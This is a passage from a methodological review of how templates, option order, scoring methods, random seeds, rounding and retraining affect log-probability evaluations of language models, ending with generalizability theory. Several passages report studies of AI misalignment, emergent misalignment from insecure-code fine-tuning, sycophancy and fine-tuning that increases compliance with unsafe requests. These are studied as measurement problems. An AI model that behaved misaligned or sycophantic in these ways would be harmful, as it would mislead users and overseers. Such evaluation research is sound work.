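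Models differ in how strongly they favor A, so labels don't shift every model's score by the same amount. According to *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, keeping the answer of interest in one fixed slot adds a different constant to each model's score. A comparison of two models' values would then include the difference between their letter preferences.

Researchers can estimate a model's letter preference from a small set of questions and divide it out of the letter probabilities. They can also avoid labels by scoring the full text of each answer, as in the study of first-person reactions, but the score then depends on the answer's length and phrasing.

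### Answer order

Reordering the answers changes each one's label and its position in the list. Models differ in which position they favor. *SCOPE* (2025) found that ChatGPT and LLaMA models most often chose the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro favored the last.

Option order can change which answer a model appears to prefer. In a simplified two-option item, let $m$ be the margin in favor of the misaligned answer from content alone, and let $b$ be the model's preference for whichever answer is labeled A. The measured margin is $m + b$ when the misaligned answer comes first and $m - b$ when it comes second. If $m$ is 0.3 nats and $b$ is 0.8 nats, the two measurements are +1.1 and −0.5, so the model appears misaligned in one order and aligned in the other. Averaging the two margins gives the correct value, 0.3. Averaging the two choices gives one half, which is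 also the result for an item with $m = -0.7$ and the same $b$. The choice flips whenever $|b| > |m|$, so even a small position preference can flip items with $m$ near zero.

Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, studied how option order affects the answers of 41 open-weight models on 12 tests, taking the most probable letter as the model's answer. They asked each question once per rotation of its options, so that each answer appeared once under each letter. A question flips if the chosen answer changes between rotations. Flips were most common when the two leading options had similar probabilities, as the simple model predicts.

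They also showed why a small letter preference can hide many flips. If a model sticks to one answer through all $K$ rotations, its choices fall once on each letter. Only the questions that flip can make the letters uneven:

$$f(r) - \frac{1}{K} = F \left( g(r) - \frac{1}{K} \right)$$

Here $f(r)$ is the share of all choices that fall on letter $r$, $F$ is the share of questions that flip, and $g(r)$ is the share of choices on letter $r$ among the questions that flip. If 40% of four-option questions flip, and 40% of the choices on those questions land on A, the model chooses A 31% of the time overall, not far above the 25% expected without bias.

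Ok and colleagues tried two remedies on tests with at least three options. In the first, they divided out the model's preference for certain option letters. In the second, they asked each question twice, with the options in one order and then in reverse, and multiplied each answer's two probabilities.

| Remedy | Accuracy range, depending on the letter of the right answer | Pairs of models whose ranking depends on the rotation |
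|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 points | 15.4% |
| Dividing out the letter preference | 9.6 points | 15.4% |
| Combining an order with its reverse | 8.2 points | 10.6% |
| Both | 5.3 points | 10.6% |

Dividing out the letter preference made accuracy depend less on the right answer's position but did not improve the rankings. Combining two option orders helped with both. It also raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points, so some of the extra stability came from models repeating the same wrong answer.

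### Where the instruction stands

Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit, which first appeared in May 2026, also measured how accuracy changed across its five prompts, this time for ten models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts were a plain paraphrase, one with the instruction moved, one with three worked examples, one with a different output format and one with no explicit instruction. The audit measured accuracy from the models' written answers, not log-probabilities.

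The instruction's position had the clearest effect. These are the results for five of the models on a test of whether a film review is positive or negative:

| Model | Instruction next to the review | Instruction moved away | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.923 | 0.488 | 0.435 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.921 | 0.860 | 0.061 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.897 | 0.832 | 0.065 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.884 | 0.434 | 0.450 |
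| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.842 | 0.620 | 0.222 |

All five models got worse, so part of the change was common to all of them. But their ranking also changed. Gemma-3-4B fell from first to fourth, and Llama-3.2-3B rose from last to third. On a test of sorting news by topic, the drops ranged from 0.232 to 0.471. On two reasoning tests, the same move changed accuracy by no more than 0.063 in either direction. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that models could treat a sentence separated from its instruction as text to continue, but they did not test this.

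Larger models weren't reliably steadier across templates. On the film reviews, the gap between a model's best and worst template was 0.028 for Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.916 for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Those figures exclude the template with a different output format, which the scoring software had mishandled. On science questions, this template asked the models to reason before answering, and average accuracy fell from 0.796 to 0.142. Almost all of that drop came from the scoring, because the software only counted an answer if the reply, or its last line, began with the right letter. When the researchers searched the same replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is", accuracy rose to 0.755.

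### The case that scoring causes the sensitivity

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the published evidence on prompt sensitivity has this problem, partly because of log-likelihood scoring. They tested seven models, four of them open-weight, on six benchmarks with 12 templates each, and compared conventional scoring with grading by a language model. The conventional method was log-likelihood over the options for three multiple-choice tests, word overlap for questions about stories, and a mathematical equivalence check for math problems. SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, had no conventional method. For the language-model grading, each tested model wrote its answer, and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether it matched the correct one.

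ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, gave the most striking result. With log-likelihood scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, its standard deviation was 0.005. (The paper gives the judged range as 0.17, which is too wide for that standard deviation. It may be a slip for 0.017.)

The rankings became steadier as well. Hua and colleagues ranked the four open-weight models under each template and averaged the rank correlation over all pairs of templates:

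| Test | Log-likelihood scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Llama-2-7B's standard deviation also fell, from 0.141 to 0.018, so the improvement can't be explained just by newer models being less prone to the problem. The benefit didn't require a judge either, since the equivalence check gave the same rank correlation as the judge on the math problems, 0.96.

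The templates may explain why log-likelihood scoring did so badly. Five of the 12 multiple-choice templates told the model to begin its reply with other words, such as "I have chosen option", and four used numbers instead of letters. If the software reads the options' probabilities at the start of the reply, a model that follows that example instruction will put most of its probability on "I", leaving very little for the options the software compares. An accuracy of 0.25, which is chance level for four options, fits this explanation.

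Log-probability scores vary across templates partly because the scoring position suits some templates better than others. Researchers can check this by reporting the option mass for each template. They can also supply the opening words that the template asks for and then read the next token, as Guo and colleagues did with their forecasts. If the variation then disappears, it came from the scoring.

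But stable judged answers don't imply stable log-probabilities. Hua and colleagues had the models always write the most probable token. Suppose a new template lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.95 to 0.60, and one wrong answer gets the rest each time. The model still writes the right answer, so its judged score doesn't change. The log-probability margin between the two answers, however, falls from 2.94 to 0.41 nats, and a researcher who reports margins would have to account for that drop.

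### Replies to the challenge

Human grading in the same paper suggests that some of the sensitivity to the template may be real. Three students graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the model's answers were right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest test, the figure was 48%.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with 13 models that wrote free-form answers to factual and math questions. They used two automatic checks to discard paraphrases that changed the meaning, and human annotators agreed that 92 to 98% of a sample asked the same thing. The usual result across the paraphrases differed from the result for the original wording on up to 23% of questions. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points, because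 changes in opposite directions cancelled out. A study of which items trigger a behavior therefore needs more wordings than a study of the overall rate.

Log-probability scoring is sometimes more stable than scoring written answers. In the 2023 formatting study, a single small change of format moved accuracy by at least five points in 11% of cases with log-probability scoring, and in 24% of cases when the written answer had to begin with the exact expected text. But *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites earlier work in which written answers were more stable than first-token probabilities when the options were reordered, in cases where the two methods disagreed.

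Judges also add errors of their own. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had several judges grade the same solutions to research-level math problems from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS judges used most of the scale, while two Qwen judges put most of their grades near 10. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) offers a benchmark for how sensitive judges are to their own prompts. Judges in safety tests can also disagree with one another.

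The judge in *Flaw or Artifact?* had an easy task, because it only had to check for a match with the correct answer in its prompt. Tests of values and misalignment have no answer key, so the judge has to decide what counts as misaligned. Capability tests are also likely to be more stable. When a model has learned an answer, it may favor that answer by several nats, and changing the template then seldom alters the choice. On a question about values, the options may be nearly tied, so a small change can alter the choice.

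### Order and wording in alignment tests

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, took more care over templates than most studies do. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on data with varying amounts of text about aligned or misaligned AI systems. They gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action, labelled A and B. Each scenario appeared in eight versions, which combined four layouts with both orders of the answers. The layouts differed in details such as whether the word "Options" introduced the list. For the base models, the prompt ended with an opening bracket, so that a letter would come next.

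Averaged over the eight versions, the base model with unfiltered training data chose the misaligned action in 45% of the scenarios for which the researchers had generated training documents. Extra documents about misaligned AI raised this to 51%, and extra documents about aligned AI lowered it to 9%. The standard error over the versions was about two percentage points for the unfiltered model, which implies that single versions typically differed from the average by four to seven points. A study with only one version could easily have missed or doubled the six-point increase, but not the 36-point decrease.

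Some prompts produced a strong preference for one letter, but Tice and colleagues report that under most of their prompts the base models chose the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. By the formula for letter shares, a model at 60% must flip on at least 20% of the scenarios. Each flip counts as half a misaligned choice when both orders are averaged, so these flips add at least ten points to the rate. A rate near 50% can therefore come from a model that is misaligned in half of the scenarios or from one that mostly follows the order of the answers. A rate of 9% is much clearer, because the model can have flipped on at most 18% of the scenarios.

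The researchers chose their prompts partly to keep this preference small. That is sensible, but it means their standard error applies to a selected set of templates. Researchers who use other templates should expect larger differences.

Changing the system prompt had a bigger effect. The table compares the unfiltered model, after further training as an assistant, with Llama-2 7B on the same scenarios:

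| System prompt | Unfiltered model, misaligned choices | Llama-2 7B, misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| Only instructions on how to answer | 34.9% | 44.1% |
| "You are an AI assistant." | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant." | 33.5% | 18.8% |

Llama-2 7B looks worse with the first prompt and better with the other two. The last prompt tells the model how to behave, so it is more than a rewording, but the comparison also reverses with the nearly neutral system prompt "You are an AI assistant."

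Order effects in other tests of values and bias have been small on average. *Stance Drift* (2026) reversed the answer options of an opinion survey, and its summary measure moved only from 0.570 to 0.584. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) rotated the options in a social-bias test that included "unknown" as an option. The model chose "unknown" 92.6% of the time when that option came first and about 95% in the other positions. But 7.8% of the items switched between "unknown" and another answer when only the position of the options changed.

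In a five-day project in 2026, participants in ARENA, an AI safety training program, tried a wider range of rewordings on 14 chat models. They used GPT-4o mini to make 26 variations of each base prompt, including typos, formatting changes, changes of tone and hypothetical framing. The prompts tested honesty, attempted persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Judges scored all the written answers, so the project did not measure log-probabilities.

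A prompt variation that raised one model's misalignment score often lowered another's, or had no effect on a different test. More capable models' scores weren't generally more stable, and changes of tone didn't matter more than changes of format. But wording did have some effect on the sycophancy test, where almost every model's score changed more between variations than between repeats of the same prompt. Only hypothetical framing shifted scores in a consistent direction, towards more sycophancy, and mainly in the weaker models.

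The project had only two base prompts for honesty, two for persuasion and three for sycophancy, with four repeats of each variation. With so few base prompts, it is hard to tell whether a rewording has a general effect or only affects one particular scenario, and more repeats of the same prompts would not have helped. Many scores were also close to 0 or 1, where they had little room to move.

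## What random seeds, training runs and hardware add

A seed is a number that fixes a random choice, so anyone who reuses the seed gets the same choice. Papers often report that a result held "across five seeds", but a study can involve several random choices, and what the report shows about reliability depends on which of them the seeds varied.

| What the seed fixes | What changes with a new seed | Do log-probabilities remove this variation? |
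|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | The tokens the model writes | Yes |
| Example selection | The worked examples in the prompt and their order | No |
| Option order | The position and label of each answer | No |
| Training | The starting values of new weights and the order of the training data | No |

The "multi-seed" check in *SHARD* (2026), a paper on a safety training method, varies only the sampled text. Retraining every model with several seeds required too many resources, so the researchers kept the trained weights fixed and sampled five answers to each of 50 prompts. They note that this doesn't replace retraining. The check would be pointless in a log-probability study, which has no sampled text to vary.

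### Repeating the same call

Repeating a log-probability measurement on the same machine shows almost nothing about its reliability across templates. Suppose a misalignment margin is +0.4 nats with one template and −0.3 nats with another. A hundred repeats with the first template would give a standard error of zero without showing that the second reverses the sign.

Repeating a question adds little even when the answers vary. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) simulated several ways to allocate a fixed number of model calls on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, counting the correct answers that models chose. Asking each question three times with one prompt wasted two-thirds of the calls. With a single prompt, the error stopped falling once there were enough calls to cover all 200 questions in the pool, but it kept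 falling when the extra calls went to other wordings of the prompt.

### Worked examples and shuffled options

Many tests put a few solved examples before the question, especially for base models, which need a pattern to continue. These examples affect the score because the model computes the answer's probability from them as well as from the question. If two of three examples end in "yes", the prompt makes "yes" look like the more common answer.

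Three solved examples can be chosen and ordered in 970,200 ways from a pool of 100, and a study with one example seed tests only one of them. Sclar and colleagues used the same examples in every format, so the choice of examples didn't contribute to the 76-point gap they found between formats. To measure both effects, a researcher should test every template with every set of examples. If the template and the examples change together, their effects can't be separated.

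Test software may also use a seed to shuffle the answer options, which turns a model's preference for one position into random error. If position raises or lowers every margin by 0.8 nats in a two-option test, shuffling 100 items gives the average margin an error with a standard deviation of 0.08 nats, but each item's own margin is still off by 0.8. Scoring every item in both orders cancels the error and makes the seed unnecessary. Messing cites earlier work in which small changes to answer order moved models by up to eight places on an MMLU leaderboard.

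### Rounding errors

Some variation comes from rounding rather than random seeds. Computers round after each step of a calculation, so the order of additions can change a sum. BF16, a common 16-bit number format for running language models, has no value between 1 and about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1 after rounding, and adding 0.0027 to that still gives 1.

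Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into parts, and the split depends on the type and number of GPUs and on the batch size, which is the number of texts they process together. A prompt can therefore get slightly different probabilities when it shares a batch with more prompts.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models in 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. They set the temperature to zero, so the models always wrote the most probable token. They also compared BF16 with FP16, a 16-bit format that rounds more finely, and the 32-bit format FP32. These are the standard deviations of accuracy on 30 competition math problems, in percentage points:

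| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

Other papers cite this study for shifts of up to nine percentage points at temperature zero. That figure is the largest standard deviation in the table, and it comes from a test where each problem is worth 3.3 points. The same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points on a set of 500 math problems.

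The two DeepSeek models reason at length before they answer, which magnifies the effect of rounding errors. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny error can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the output then continues from different text. Measuring the log-probability of a fixed reply avoids this because the software supplies the earlier tokens, leaving only the rounding error itself.

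Rounding error is usually small. *Relax* (2026) compares the log-probabilities that a training program and a text-generation program compute from the same weights. For Qwen3-4B, they differed by 0.0122 nats in BF16 and 0.0016 in FP16. In Chatterjee and colleagues' test of Llama-3-8B, a new multiple-choice template changed log-probabilities by 1.106 nats per token, about 90 times the BF16 difference. This comparison is rough because the models differ.

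Individual cases can be worse. Yuan and colleagues found different probabilities at a point where two of their BF16 runs diverged. One run gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave them 46.64% and 46.65%. The log-probability gap between the two words therefore differed by 0.125 nats between runs. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports that, for four models in BF16, the maximum difference in token probability between hardware settings averaged 0.008 to 0.032. Calculation routines that always add numbers in the same order reduced this difference to exactly zero.

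Errors also add up over a long reply. If each of 50 tokens is off by 0.0122 nats, the total is off by about 0.09 nats when the errors are independent and by 0.61 nats when they all have the same sign. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) found that the mismatch in whole-reply log-probability grew with reply length and was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16.

Scores that depend on the most probable token can flip when only the batch size changes. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested this on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The most probable first token changed for 2.1% of prompts in BF16, 0.4% in FP16 and none in FP32. Most of these prompts were film-review sentences and text messages with no answer options, so many next words were plausible. Scores on a test with two clear options would probably flip less often. Khatri also found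 that the errors inside the models had no consistent direction, which suggests that they would largely cancel in an average over many items.

Mixture-of-experts models are less predictable because they send each token through a few of many sub-networks, and a rounding error can change which ones. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far a token's log-odds differed between two programs running the same weights. The differences were close to zero for every token in an ordinary model and for most tokens in a mixture-of-experts model, where a few were very large. After further training of a mixture-of-experts model, the odds from one program averaged 7.07 times the odds from the other, because rare extreme tokens dominated the average. An unexpected margin from one of these models is worth recomputing with another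 batch size before anyone interprets it.

FP32 removes most of the problem. It takes about twice the memory and time of BF16, but scoring fixed replies needs so little computation that many researchers can still use FP32.

### Hosted models that change without notice

Companies that host models combine requests from many customers into batches and may send identical requests to different machines. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and found that the log-probabilities of the next token fluctuated around steady averages. Repeating a call therefore helps, but only against this fluctuation.

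The provider may also change the weights or the software. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 hosted endpoints (each one model at one provider) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, about one endpoint in five would change during a three-month study. The number varied a lot between providers, from none across OpenAI's 19 endpoints to nine across Fireworks' 14. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, so a hosted copy of a public model may not stay the same as the published one.

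These counts leave out small changes. To avoid false alarms, the researchers counted a change only if log-probabilities shifted by more than 1 nat on average and the shift was far outside the endpoint's usual variation. A shift of 1 nat is about as large as the template effect in Llama-3-8B. The method also can't distinguish new weights from new software, and none of the four providers the researchers asked gave details.

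Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, advises researchers to record the provider, model version and query date. They can also check the model by sending a fixed short prompt before, during and after a study. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that an hourly check would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

### Training the same model twice

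A new training seed produces different weights. Researchers often fine-tune large models with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The seed sets the random starting values of some of the added weights and the order of the training data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a LoRA recipe with only the seed changed and tested the models without random sampling. The variation between runs was about twice the error bar that papers usually quote, which ignores differences between runs.

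Safety scores also vary with the training seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on two harmless sets of instructions, using five seeds for each combination. A judge counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. Some of that gap probably comes from random sampling of the answers. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every combination, so the direction of the effect was much more reliable than its size.

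Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model broadly harmful. They trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, with two seeds. A judge graded the models' written completions of 240 prompts from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how many points lower the insecure-code version scored, for the five models with a significant effect on at least one seed:

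| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

A study using only seed 100 would have reported emergent misalignment in two of the 12 models, and one using only seed 200 in five. The direction was again the same with both seeds.

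### The retraining floor

Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, measured the effect of training seeds directly in log-probabilities. They wanted to divide the credit for a model's behavior among nine sources of training data using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. An exact calculation would require training 511 models, one for every combination of sources. They proposed training only nine, one per source, and adding up the changes in log-probability. To judge whether the errors of this shortcut were acceptable, they needed to know how much two runs of the same training would differ with different seeds.

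Their test set had 512 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. For each prompt $j$ they computed the margin $G_j$ of the preferred reply over the rejected one, with no correction for length. The disagreement between two models is the average absolute difference in their margins:

$$d(G, G') = \frac{|G_1 - G'_1| + |G_2 - G'_2| + \dots + |G_M - G'_M|}{M}$$

Here $M$ is 512. They then trained on the same data in the same order with $R = 3$ training seeds. The retraining floor is the average disagreement over all pairs of runs:

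$$d_{\text{floor}} = \frac{2}{R(R-1)} \sum_{r < r'} d\left(G^{(r)}, G^{(r')}\right)$$

Dividing any other disagreement by this floor gives a ratio, where 1 means changing the method made no more difference than changing the seed. Across four small models, the shortcut's errors and the effects of processing the sources in a different order were both at most twice the floor.

For the smallest model, with 135 million parameters, Tamine and colleagues also compared training on the sources one after another with training on all of them together. They judged the difference against the largest average disagreement between repeats of the same procedure, which is closely related to the floor.

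| Number of sources | Between repeats of one procedure (nats) | Between the two procedures (nats) | Pairs ranked differently by the two procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.3% |
| 6 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 2.2% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 1.30 | 3.0% |

Changing only the seed therefore moved the typical margin by 0.6 to 0.9 nats. Researchers who trained one model with each procedure could easily mistake most of the 0.73 nats in the top row for an effect of the procedure.

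A ratio below 2 is still a lenient standard. If the disagreements behave like independent random errors, their squares add. A ratio of 1.4, as with nine sources, then means the real difference between the procedures is about as large as the effect of the seed, and a ratio of 2 means it is 1.7 times as large. The floor also describes individual pairs of replies. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in an average over all pairs, so testing a claim about an average margin requires the averages from several runs.

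### Claims about weights and claims about training

Whether a study needs several training runs depends on its claim. "This published model gives the misaligned reply a higher probability" is a claim about one set of weights. Another training run would produce a different model, so testing this claim doesn't require averaging over training seeds, although the choice of template and items still matters.

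The claim that training on insecure code makes models misaligned is about a method, so a single trained model is a sample of one. Schreiber and Goldstein's two runs with Llama-3.1-70B gave effects of 0.99 and 2.06 points. With each run as one observation, the standard 95% confidence interval for the method's average effect is −5.3 to 8.3 points. More test prompts would make each run's score more precise but would not show how much a third run might differ.

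The small effect of a training choice can disappear when a model is retrained with new seeds. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a competition entry, increasing the training set from 2,000 to 2,600 items originally lowered the error score by 0.014. With three new training seeds, the same increase changed the score by −0.001, +0.005 and −0.001.

Many log-probability measurements from a single training run can hide how much results vary between runs. Tan and colleagues trained models on answers in Spanish and capital letters, with an instruction in the training data that asked for one of the two traits. They wanted to keep the model from showing that trait once the instruction was removed. One of their graphs follows the log-probabilities of ten replies during training, but it has only one run per condition, so the spread among the replies doesn't show how much another run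 would differ. They also tested the method on other models and traits, which is better evidence for it. Wu and colleagues found their belief effect in all ten models they trained, so a lucky seed is unlikely to explain it.

Repeat runs should also include the training stage that the claim is about. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) examines training on alignment-related text before the final fine-tuning. Most of its results use a single model, because retraining takes far more compute than retesting the same model. It also repeats the fine-tuning several times from one midtrained model, which shows how much fine-tuning adds to the variation, but a claim about midtraining would need several midtraining runs.

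## How generalizability theory separates the sources of variance

Templates, option order, worked examples and training seeds can all change a log-probability score. A researcher who averages margins over 100 items in one template needs to know how large these effects are compared with real differences between models, and which effects the averaging has reduced. Generalizability theory is a way to calculate both. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out for tests and ratings of people in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972).

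Earlier test theory divided a score into a true value and a single random error. *Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) quotes Cronbach and colleagues' starting point that a test score is "only one of many scores that might serve the same purpose". A different examiner, day or set of questions would have produced a different, equally acceptable score. The ideal number would be the average over all acceptable conditions, called the universe score. Reliability is how well one observed score approximates that average.

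### The object, the facets and the acceptable templates

A researcher has to make three choices before estimating anything. One is the object of measurement, the thing the scores should tell apart. When a study compares models, the object is the model. In Lin's study of depression ratings, the object was the interviewed patient, and the language models were part of the measuring instrument. A researcher who wants to know which scenarios bring out misaligned answers in a single model would make the item the object. The mathematics is the same in each case, but results for one object don't apply to another, because a test that separates items well can still separate models badly.

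The analyst also chooses the facets, which are the measurement conditions that could have been different, such as template, item or example seed. The analysis can estimate how much variance a facet contributes only if that facet varies in the data. If a study uses the same worked examples throughout, any difference in how the models respond to those examples looks like a real difference between models.

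NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), a set of teaching slides, uses "population" for the objects of measurement and "universe" for the conditions. According to Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2025), a teaching module first printed in 1992, the investigator decides which conditions are acceptable and so belong in the universe, and other people may reasonably disagree. For example, a researcher who accepts only college instructors as essay graders is asking about a different universe from one who accepts school teachers.

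For language models, the hard part is deciding which templates are versions of the same question. Lin's five wordings included an instruction to imagine being a psychiatrist and an instruction to count a symptom as absent unless the patient explicitly reported it. The first changes only the supposed rater, but the second changes the rating rule, and it lowered the typical share of patients who screened positive by 27 percentage points. A researcher who accepts both wordings will find a larger template effect than one who rejects the second.

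A universe can also be too narrow. Messing had a language model rephrase one instruction, and treats the resulting estimate of prompt variance as a lower bound because instructions from different researchers would probably differ more. Any reliability figure therefore applies to a particular set of acceptable templates, and readers need to see that set.

### A model for a margin

Suppose a researcher measures the misalignment margin of every model on every item in every template. This is a crossed design, which keeps the effects of templates and items apart. The margin of model $m$ in template $t$ on item $i$ is then a sum of effects:

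$$X_{mti} = \mu + \nu_m + \nu_t + \nu_i + \nu_{mt} + \nu_{mi} + \nu_{ti} + \nu_{mti}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and each $\nu$ is a departure from it that averages zero. Each kind of effect has its own variance, called a variance component. The components in this table are invented, and the rest of the section uses them as its main example.

| Component | What it means | Invented variance (squared nats) |
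|---|---|---|
| Model, $\sigma^2_m$ | Some models have higher margins overall | 1.0 |
| Template, $\sigma^2_t$ | A template raises or lowers every model's margins | 0.3 |
| Item, $\sigma^2_i$ | An item produces high or low margins in every model | 4.0 |
| Model × template, $\sigma^2_{mt}$ | A template raises some models' margins more than others' | 0.6 |
| Model × item, $\sigma^2_{mi}$ | An item raises some models' margins more than others' | 2.0 |
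| Template × item, $\sigma^2_{ti}$ | A template affects some items more than others, in every model | 0.5 |
| Residual, $\sigma^2_{mti}$ | Everything else, including effects specific to one model, template and item | 3.0 |

The components add up to 11.4, so real differences between models make up only 9% of the variance in a single margin. Nobody should compare models on one item, though, so the reliability of a comparison depends on how much of the other 91% remains after averaging.

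With only one score for each combination of model, template and item, the residual mixes random noise with any peculiar reaction a model has to one item in one template. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, recommends repeated trials to separate the two. That helps with sampled answers, but log-probabilities barely change on repetition, so nearly all of their residual is a real interaction between model, template and item.

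### Relative error and absolute error

Suppose a researcher averages each model's margins over $n_t$ templates and $n_i$ items. The variance of an average of independent effects is their variance divided by the number of effects. The average contains $n_t$ different model×template effects, so they contribute $\sigma^2_{mt}/n_t$ to its variance. Adding items doesn't reduce this contribution, because every item in the same template has the same model×template effect.

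When all models take the same test, the template, item and template×item effects raise or lower every model's average by the same amount. They cancel when the researcher compares models. What remains is the relative error, with variance

$$\sigma^2(\delta) = \frac{\sigma^2_{mt}}{n_t} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mi}}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mti}}{n_t n_i}$$

Those shared effects don't cancel when the level of the score matters, as in the claim that a model's average margin is above zero. The absolute error includes them:

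$$\sigma^2(\Delta) = \sigma^2(\delta) + \frac{\sigma^2_t}{n_t} + \frac{\sigma^2_i}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{ti}}{n_t n_i}$$

Each kind of error has its own coefficient. The generalizability coefficient, Eρ², is the share of variance in the averaged scores that comes from real differences between models when only their relative positions matter. The dependability coefficient, Φ, is the same share when the level matters:

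$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2(\delta)} \qquad\qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2(\Delta)}$$

Both coefficients range from 0 to 1, and Φ can't be higher than Eρ² because absolute error includes all relative error. If a second researcher repeated the study with new templates and items from the same universe, the two sets of model averages would correlate at about Eρ². *The Generalizability-Theory Core*, a guide to the aiEvalR software package, recommends Eρ² for ranking systems and Φ for deciding whether a system meets a fixed threshold.

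With one template and 100 items, the invented components give a relative error of 0.6 + 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.65, so Eρ² is 1.0 / 1.65, or 0.61. The absolute error also includes the shared effects, 0.3 + 0.04 + 0.005, which bring it to 0.995, so Φ is 1.0 / 1.995, or 0.50.

A G-study estimates the components. A D-study puts them into these formulas to predict the reliability of other designs, without any new measurements:

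| Invented design | Relative error | Absolute error | Eρ² | Φ | Chance of ranking two models wrongly if they truly differ by 1 nat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 template, 100 items | 0.650 | 0.995 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 19% |
| 1 template, 1,000 items | 0.605 | 0.910 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 18% |
| 10 templates, 100 items | 0.083 | 0.154 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.7% |

The last column assumes normally distributed errors. The designs in the bottom two rows each take 1,000 measurements per model, but their reliability differs greatly. With one template, Eρ² cannot exceed 0.625 even with infinitely many items, because adding items does not reduce the model×template component of 0.6. A very large test set can therefore make a result look precise without making it much more likely that another researcher's template would give the same ranking.

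How much additional templates improve the ranking depends on the variance components, so a researcher can't know whether they would help without measuring those components. If the model×template variance were 0.01 instead of 0.6, one template and 100 items would already give an Eρ² of 0.94, and more templates would hardly improve the ranking.

### Older measures of reliability

Many papers report other reliability measures, and most of them vary only one facet. Cronbach's alpha, which Cronbach published before generalizability theory, measures how consistently the items in a test rank the objects. For $n$ items, it compares the variance of each item's scores, $\sigma^2_j$, with the variance of the total score, $\sigma^2_X$:

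$$\alpha = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j \sigma^2_j}{\sigma^2_X}\right)$$

If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is zero. As the items become more positively correlated, the variance of the total grows well beyond that sum and alpha approaches 1.

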